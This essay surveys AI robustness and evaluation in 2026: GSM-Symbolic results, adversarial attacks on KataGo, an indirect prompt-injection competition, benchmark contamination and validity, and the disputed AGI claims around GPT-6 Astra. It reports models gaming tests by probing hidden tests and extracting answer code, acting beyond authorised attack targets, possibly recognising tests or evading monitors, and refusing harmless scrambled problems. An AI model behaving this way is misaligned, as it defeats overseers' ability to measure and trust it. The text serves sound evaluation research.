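Language models learn from far larger and more varied datasets than ImageNet, but irrelevant details can still mislead them. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on variations of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. In a further test, they added a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total.

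| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |

Most of the stronger models still did poorly after being shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, though some weaker models improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate steps they saw in training rather than reason logically.

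Critics first challenged the results from changing names and numbers. With only 100 original problems, a gap of a few points may be due to chance. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. It found weak evidence that the models as a group did worse. The new numbers were also larger in at least one template, where a total of 62 toys became a number between 100 and 500. People and models both make more arithmetic mistakes with larger numbers. For one small model, the critics estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower its score on that template by 4.5 points, compared with its overall drop of 5.9.

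In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions, but thought extensive statistical testing added little to their main point. That is a weak defence of the name and number results, which depend on small differences, but a better one of the results for irrelevant clauses, which the critics found significant for every model.

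In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the names-and-numbers test on 20 of the open models. Eight models' scores changed significantly, and larger numbers accounted for half of those cases. When they rewrote the example solutions in four other styles, five of the eight no longer showed a significant effect in any of the four. The remaining failures seemed to have different causes in different models, such as poor arithmetic or losing track of which number belonged to what.

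Newer models have even less trouble. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 altered problems. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points when it reasoned in words, and its answers changed from right to wrong on only 1.8% of problems. Letting it write code instead did not help.

It is less clear whether irrelevant clauses still lower accuracy. Apple did not release its set, so the forum post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for its 2026 tests of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On all 945 usable problems, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked each clause and rejected any that a reasonable reader might include in the calculation, such as a mention of last month's price. On the 117 remaining problems, accuracy fell by zero to two points, too little to distinguish from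 chance.

The post concludes that the models had mostly made sensible guesses about ambiguous questions. This probably explains part of the original result, but if GPT-5.5 is confused by the same clauses as the models under test, it will label them ambiguous and remove exactly the problems that those models get wrong. A second model doing the same check kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, although the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. Some of the 2024 failures were also unreasonable. When one problem asked what a customer should pay now and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, o1-preview applied a 10% discount.

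*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates ambiguity from distraction more clearly. Adding a sentence with no digits did not measurably lower scores. When the models reasoned step by step, adding a sentence that repeated a number from the misleading clause, but used it in a context irrelevant to the calculation, lowered scores by about five points. The misleading clause itself lowered them by about twice as much. Ambiguity cannot easily explain the five-point drop, because the sentence with the repeated number gave the models no reason to change their calculation. The study intervened in the models' internal workings, so it presumably used open models rather than the strongest commercial ones.

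Harsher tests still show large differences between models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of problems from a difficult American school competition in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or writing them in a zigzag across a grid. They told each model how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two of the open models lost about half. Some of those losses may be due to a limit on answer length, since running out of space counted as a wrong answer.

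Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the problems as attacks. A refusal is a failure for someone who wants an answer, but it is not evidence of poor reasoning.

A more ordinary change than writing questions in zigzags was to put several unrelated problems in one request. Every open model did worse on the last problem than when it got that problem alone.

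### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

In the board game Go, the gap between average and worst-case performance is much larger. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. It could make only legal moves, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

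The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well, and it lost to human amateurs. Human experts could learn the strategy and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training data. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, reports that the May 2023 network then beat the original attacker in 94% of games, even when it did not look ahead at future moves. But the researchers retrained the attacker, and it won 47% of its games against a network from the same month. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes this result and a later attack on the May 2024 network.

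Researchers also tried alternating between attack and defence, so that each new KataGo trained against the latest attacker. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), by the research group FAR.AI, every version learned to resist all the attackers it had faced but remained vulnerable to the next one. The table includes the last of these versions. "Visits" are the positions KataGo examines before each move, so more visits make it stronger.

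| KataGo network | Visits per move | Attacker | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest in the 2022 study | 10 million | Original | 72% |
| May 2023 | No search | Original | 6% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained | 47% |
| December 2023 | 512 | New type of attack | 91% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | Retrained | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | Newly trained | 42% |

The rows don't show a trend, because the number of visits varies. Still, only a superhuman opponent could beat KataGo by ordinary play, whereas human experts reproduced the later attacks too. In the conference version of *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2025) also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one. None of the three defences withstood an attacker that could adapt to it.

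Go is a favourable case for the defender because the rules never change and KataGo learned by playing against itself, which should have helped it find and fix its own weaknesses. Wang and colleagues concluded that greater capability is not enough for robustness and that developers have to work on robustness directly.

### Hidden instructions aimed at agents

An agent that reads email or web pages can come across text an attacker planted to make it act against its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed.

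*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, most of them released in 2025, about 272,000 times. Of those attacks, 8,648 succeeded. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary job and let the attacker control one piece of outside text. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

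| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Attack success rate | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which an attack succeeded at least once | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

These two models were the most and least resistant of the 13. Across the whole group, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that called other programs, 3.1% against agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5% against coding agents.

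The attack success rate is an average over all attempts, including those by people who were still learning. An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, so the share of scenarios broken is closer to a worst-case measure. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 35% of scenarios, although only 0.5% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 39% of the time. The real chances varied a lot, since Opus 4.5 withstood every attempt in 24 scenarios.

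More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between resistance and scores on a test of graduate-level science, and it could have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, both scored about 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. Which company trained the model, and how, seemed to matter more.

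Developers can make models more resistant to attack, however. When the researchers replayed a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The competition did not include the leading models of late 2026, so attacks may succeed less often on those models than they did in the competition.

Competitors also had advantages that most real attackers lack. They could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on a model's vulnerability to a single message. But an attack counted as a success only if the competitor submitted it for judging, so some that worked may have gone unrecorded. Real attackers could also send several messages and adapt to the agent's replies.

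### Do such failures show a lack of understanding?

Mirzadeh and colleagues treated odd failures as evidence that models match patterns without understanding. The Go results support this view better than the mathematics results do, because newer models make few of the same mathematical mistakes, while KataGo kept losing to new attackers. It fell into traps that amateurs avoid, despite far more practice than any person could have.

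A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggests that KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or it might have so many small errors that somebody can always find another. Later experiments favour the second explanation, since nine rounds of repairs did not remove its weaknesses. But KataGo must have learned a great deal about Go to beat professionals in ordinary games, so its defeats show only that some of what it learned is faulty.

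People also have exploitable blind spots. Optical illusions work even on people who know about them, and employees pay fake invoices. KataGo's attacker could practise against a frozen copy for as long as its computing budget lasted, whereas a human champion would start to adapt after a loss or two. An opponent who could erase a champion's memory after every game would probably find some reliable tricks too. Since both people and machines have worst-case failures, it seems fairer to ask whether a failure matters in use.

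That standard can still be stricter for machines. A person who has been tricked may warn colleagues, but every copy of a network has the same weakness until its developers retrain it, so an attack that works on one customer's agent may work on thousands of others.

The danger also depends on how often people attack. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside messages a day and one in 10,000 is hostile. If 0.5% of hostile messages succeed, an attack would succeed about once every five and a half years. If a determined group sent the agent 50 hostile messages a day, one would succeed about every four days. Someone using KataGo to practise Go can ignore its blind spots, but a company has to take such weaknesses seriously if its agent can pay invoices.

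Dziemian and colleagues recommend that, besides training models to resist attacks, developers limit what an agent can do and keep text from outsiders away from the part of the system that chooses its actions.

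## Can the tests themselves be trusted?

An AI system's score can be accurate and still lead people to a false conclusion. For example, the model may have seen the questions before, or a marking program may have passed work that an employer would send back. Most of these problems make a system look more capable than it is, but a badly run test can also make it look less capable.

### Does the test match its name?

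Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. If a test of reasoning also requires a lot of specialist knowledge, a model that reasons well may fail because it lacks that knowledge.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences up to 2024. A keyword search found 2,189 papers. The researchers used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, and 29 experts then selected 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

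Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the ability they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages are approximate, because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately well. The review also left out tests that companies release without peer review.

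The source of the questions can limit what a score shows. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses an exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers first define the ability they want to measure, and test any side skills separately, such as giving answers in a strict format.

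Researchers can also look for side skills in the results themselves. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from a nonprofit research institute, uses item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of each question at the same time. A standard version for two abilities is:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ − *d*

Here *p* is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the model's two abilities, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are how much the question depends on each, and *d* reflects the question's difficulty. Ai2 analysed the results of 100 open models on 16 benchmarks without specifying what any benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main abilities, which corresponded to general reasoning and safety.

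Most of the benchmarks matched their labels. The clearest exception was BBQ, a test of social stereotypes usually grouped with safety tests. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. In one question, a grandfather and grandson try to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who is who. A low score may therefore partly reflect weak reasoning rather than social bias.

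This does not prove that BBQ fails to measure bias. Most of the other safety tests concerned harmful requests, so "safety" in this analysis may mean little more than refusing them. All the models also dated from March 2025 or earlier.

### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because companies train models on text from across the internet. One way to detect it is to put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in the test files. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on those files, but one that can't may still have been trained on a copy without the canary.

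Another way is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores drop. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Descriptions of older flaws may have been in the training data, so OpenAI built a second version using flaws from June to August 2026.

| Model | ExploitBench | Version with recent flaws |
|---|---|---|
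| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Part of the drop may instead be because the recent flaws are harder to exploit or because OpenAI set a stricter standard for success. Testing an older model, trained before either set of flaws became public, would help separate these explanations, since contamination could not cause a drop in its score. Astra still scores well above Sol on the new version, so the improvement between them did not come only from remembering more old flaws.

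Many designers keep their test questions private, but this doesn't prevent every kind of exposure. FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, along with their solutions. Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of those it didn't. Contamination would have raised the score on the first group, not the second, and the difference may be due to chance.

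Keeping test questions private can't stop developers from training on similar problems, as probably happened with the ARC puzzles, or from gradually settling on methods that happen to raise a popular benchmark's score. And unless the model runs on the evaluator's own computers, each test sends the questions to someone else's computers.

Problems that nobody has solved avoid some of these difficulties. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. A model trained before then could not have memorised a solution. As people or machines solve the problems, Epoch AI can limit comparisons of newer models to the problems that were still open when the models' training ended.

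### From 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath

For Tier 4 of FrontierMath, professors and postdoctoral researchers typically spent several weeks on a piece of research, then turned it into a problem whose answer a program could check. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, reports that the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025, when Tier 4 appeared, to GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

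The two scores come from different versions of the test. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven in June 2026. Two of the remaining 43 are public and excluded from the score, so 97.6% means 40 out of 41. These changes explain very little of the rise. Even if nobody could have answered any of the 19 faulty problems correctly in 2025, leaving them out would have raised a score of 5% to only about 8%.

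Astra's score is strong evidence that it can find the answers to research-level problems when those answers are already known, but weaker evidence that it can justify them, because the program checks only the final answer. Earlier models often found numerical shortcuts. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said Astra's solution was close to the intended one (quoted by 量子位).

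Astra did much worse on the Erdős problems, where it had to settle an open question and write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem, it solved two of the 68, or 3%. The four other models solved none.

Part of that gap comes from the requirement to use Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a result that the written proof could cite. The 3% therefore reflects the difficulty of formalising proofs as well as discovering them. AI systems had already solved some important open problems, but Astra's result suggests that in September they were still unlikely to solve any particular one at that budget.

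On Tier 4, a later model can beat Astra by at most one problem. A full score in one subject also may not carry over to another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

### Code that passes its tests but not its reviewers

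SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automated tests check it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes that five AI models wrote for 95 problems in three of the projects.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted. They didn't know who had written what, and they approved only 68% of the human changes. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were about 24 percentage points lower than those based on the tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the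 tests.

Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke another part of the program or didn't fix the original problem. Using the maintainers' verdicts lowered the estimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon from about 50 minutes to eight, although the narrow range of task lengths makes both figures uncertain.

The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers judged solutions to old problems without their usual automatic checks. The newest model dated from 2025. The evidence that the gap was widening was weak, and it disappeared when METR looked only at the leading models.

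Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that tests from open-source projects are sometimes too strict because they were written to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked, though it had not chosen them at random. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already argued in February that contamination and flawed tests made SWE-bench Verified a poor measure of progress among the best models.

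Expert review can catch faults that a program would miss. In October, First Proof (2026) had 30 experts grade anonymous solutions to ten research problems in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, but only four of its ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Such reviews are hard to run on a large scale. With only ten problems, one disputed solution changes the score by ten percentage points.

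### How cheating changes the result

An agent that can run code may find a way to pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) counts this as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In its June evaluation, METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Sol sometimes submitted code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

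The model's 50% time horizon, the human length of tasks it completes half the time, depended enormously on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That seems better than crediting a model with an ability it hasn't shown, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. If Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, leaving out the runs where it cheated would remove mostly failures and make the estimated horizon too long. Excluding those runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

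METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, which makes the 270-hour estimate hard to believe. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate would put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

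Evaluators can close the loopholes they find, inspect the runs and publish the results under each way of treating cheating, as METR did. METR also thinks the wording of a task affects how often models cheat, so clearer rules might help. But undetected cheating still counts as success. In a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, agents looked for information about how the evaluators were scoring them.

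### When a model recognises a test

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This matters because a model might behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model breaks the rules on 10% of the jobs it takes to be real and on none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, evaluators will measure a violation rate of 1%, but users will experience 10%.

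A model's awareness that it is being tested affects tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. Recognising a test won't help a model prove a theorem that is beyond it, though the model could deliberately underperform. Awareness alone doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in tests, but it does mean that evaluators need other evidence that good behaviour will continue in use.

OpenAI gave models, including GPT-6 Astra and Sol, a difficult or impossible cybersecurity task and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But before Astra's release, METR had warned that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour might increase its concern, because a model could have learned to evade detection.

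OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety report published with the model, gives some reason for that caution. Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring. Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed for complex tasks, and these results don't show that it hid anything in the cybersecurity test. The perfect result is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if evaluators could be sure that Astra had not recognised the test.

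More realistic tests would help, as would records from real use. METR says OpenAI uncovered relevant incidents by monitoring the agents its own staff use. But METR thinks that tests before release cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade such monitoring, and that outside evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.

### When the test hides an ability

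Evaluators can also conclude that a system lacks an ability when it only lacked the right instructions, tools or budget, a mistake researchers call under-elicitation. For instance, changing the harness raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9%, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults that maintainers found in AI-written code.

FrontierMath had similar problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 the group let models process ten times as much text, because models were hitting the old limit more and more often. A few months earlier, connection errors had interrupted Grok 4 on eight of 48 problems, and these were generally marked wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%. Solving all eight would have raised its score to about 19%, but it did so poorly on the other 40 that the errors probably made little difference to its score.

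Spending more money can make a larger difference. In the First Proof trial, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, a harness built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888. A mathematician deciding what to buy would want both results, because the first was much cheaper per problem and the second is closer to the model's limit.

Evaluators can test for under-elicitation by raising the budget and checking whether the score rises. Epoch AI did this less formally with the Erdős problems, giving Astra more attempts, larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved three more problems at costs of $363 to $1,384 each, all above the original $300 limit, so the benchmark run had missed some of what the model could do. But the whole effort cost over $220,000, and 172 attempts at the other 63 problems produced no solutions. Those failures are better evidence of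 a real limit than the original run, at least for the budgets and set-ups Epoch AI tried.

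## What happened when company leaders said the threshold had been reached?

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Many of Astra's test results were already public, so the argument that followed was largely about how to interpret them.

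### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman's own claims were more cautious than the slogan. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes another account of the briefing, in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said most people's threshold might be crossed by Astra, the model before it or the model after it.

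Brockman hinted at computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software as a person does, as a criterion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman saw it as a possible start of the AGI era. But Brockman didn't say how well a model must do it.

Huang's post had no such hedges. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), it was a reply to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, and it gave the number of Nvidia chips used in training. Huang had already declared AGI in March, when he defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). The September post did not mention that standard. If AGI had already arrived in March, Astra cannot have been the model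 that first reached it.

The AGI Society found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a level of evidence. The Next Web disagrees about Brockman. It reports that he used OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans", but its quotations from him do not contain those words. Even if he had that phrase in mind, it doesn't specify which humans to compare Astra with or what to measure.

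### When the word had legal force

Brockman could not have spoken so freely a few years earlier. According to OpenAI's published account of its corporate structure, Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when AGI had arrived. The company's charter defined AGI but gave no test for it. By declaring that AGI had arrived, the board could therefore have cut off Microsoft, the company's largest investor, from OpenAI's most valuable systems.

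The two companies changed this in October 2025. They jointly announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would extend until 2032, including models built after AGI. Confirmation by the panel would still have ended the agreement under which OpenAI shared revenue with Microsoft, and it could have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods before the 2030 expiry date.

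虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that a later revision also replaced the AGI trigger with a fixed term. When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He could welcome people to the AGI era without convening a panel or changing a payment. This removed one motive for declaring AGI early, but also the main reason to be careful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

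### Astra and the older tests

On 10 September, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, some of them long before language models existed.

| Test | What the machine has to do | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Converse as a person would | From earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace test | Create something its designers cannot account for | From earlier GPT models |
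| Nilsson's employment test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | Scores on selected work tasks |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | None possible without a robot |
| Robot student test | Earn a degree alongside human students | None possible without a robot |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | Tested directly |

The AGI Society marked the first two tests as having only "prior GPT evidence". The entries for the employment, coffee and student tests follow from what those tests require, since Astra is software and its workplace scores cover selected tasks rather than whole jobs. The society also lists measures from other fields, such as driving and robotics, and notes that Astra has not been directly evaluated on some proposed aspects of general intelligence.

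Earlier models' results in the imitation game cannot support the claim that AGI arrived with Astra, even though it is reasonable to expect a newer model to hold a conversation at least as well as its predecessors. If passing the game is enough to show AGI, the threshold was crossed before Astra; otherwise, the earlier results are irrelevant to the claim.

People can also credit Astra with another system's work. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the combined abilities of several systems.

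### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, answered Huang by pointing to a list he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the list in December 2024 as the basis of a bet. It has four tasks for ordinary adults, two for experts and four for the most proficient people. They do not label each task, but the order suggests this grouping:

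| Comparison group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

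If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A single system doesn't have to do every task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The judges will ask whether each task was feasible with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

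Eight is a demanding threshold. A system that completed all six tasks in the first two groups would need two more from the last. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete, but very few well-educated adults could pass. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but not that a system with six lacks it, so a low count would be weak evidence against Huang's claim.

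There was no official count in December 2026 because the bet leaves the decision to a panel of judges, who may take months, and doesn't provide for a running total. Marcus had forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the bet's tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

The evidence since then is uneven. The recent AI proofs of famous conjectures are strong candidates for the discovery task, if the judges accept mathematics as science. Astra's formal version of the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, but the bet requires success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas. ARC-AGI-3 shows that Astra can learn small grid games quickly, but the bet requires it to learn "almost any" video game. Any count of completed tasks is a guess until someone commissions the books and screenplays and finds judges for them.

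### Which criterion each response relied on

Blaise Agüera y Arcas judges AGI by the breadth of tasks a system can handle, and told Musser that it arrived with language models. Newer models can handle an even wider range by using other programs where they are weak. On this view, Brockman was right that AGI is here, but it arrived several years before he said so.

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects that such models learn wastefully. He thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet. Astra used moves efficiently on ARC-AGI-3, but that does not answer his objection, because the benchmark does not count what a model learned in training. Bach's standard is higher than human-level intelligence, however, since he describes a system that is more compact than a person, has read far less and reasons much better.

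Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, looks for originality. He has been using Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. That may well be true of his own work with it, but it is hard to extend to mathematics. Mathematicians had recently shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 240 of each other, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped to cut the distance to 186. We can't tell from the result alone whether that took a creative spark or a skilful combination of known methods.

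Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales applies the strictest standard of range, requiring a system to match all human cognitive abilities. He told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra did, and he expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure would show that Astra isn't AGI if AGI means every ability, but not on the grid of levels, where a system has to reach the standard on most tasks. Walsh also doubts that there will ever be a single test.

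Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asks why economic value should define general intelligence, and which humans a system must be smarter than. She does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to call the claim unproven rather than false.

Marcus made a similar complaint about Huang, who he said had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him and replies that critics are moving the goalposts and that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence. That is a fair point about the tasks, but it doesn't supply the evidence missing from Huang's claim.

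The economist Basil Halperin would look for signs of AGI in real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise real rates by about a point, so 10% growth would push them to around 10%. Roytburg reports that Astra's release barely moved them. Real rates are a useful check on forecasts of explosive growth, but they reflect what investors expect AI to do to the economy, so a very capable system could leave them unchanged if investors expected companies to adopt it slowly.

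The article from 虎嗅网 argues that the dispute would have disappeared if AI had really crossed the threshold. That would follow if everyone were using the same criterion, but Agüera y Arcas and Bach use different ones, so they could agree on every fact about Astra and still reach opposite verdicts.

### Could any of these definitions settle the dispute?

A framework published in June 2026, called DAF-AGI, tries to answer this question. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones rates definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria:

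- **Testability:** whether competent evaluators could agree that a system had passed or failed.
- **Generality:** whether the definition demands breadth, over a range fixed before anyone sees the results.
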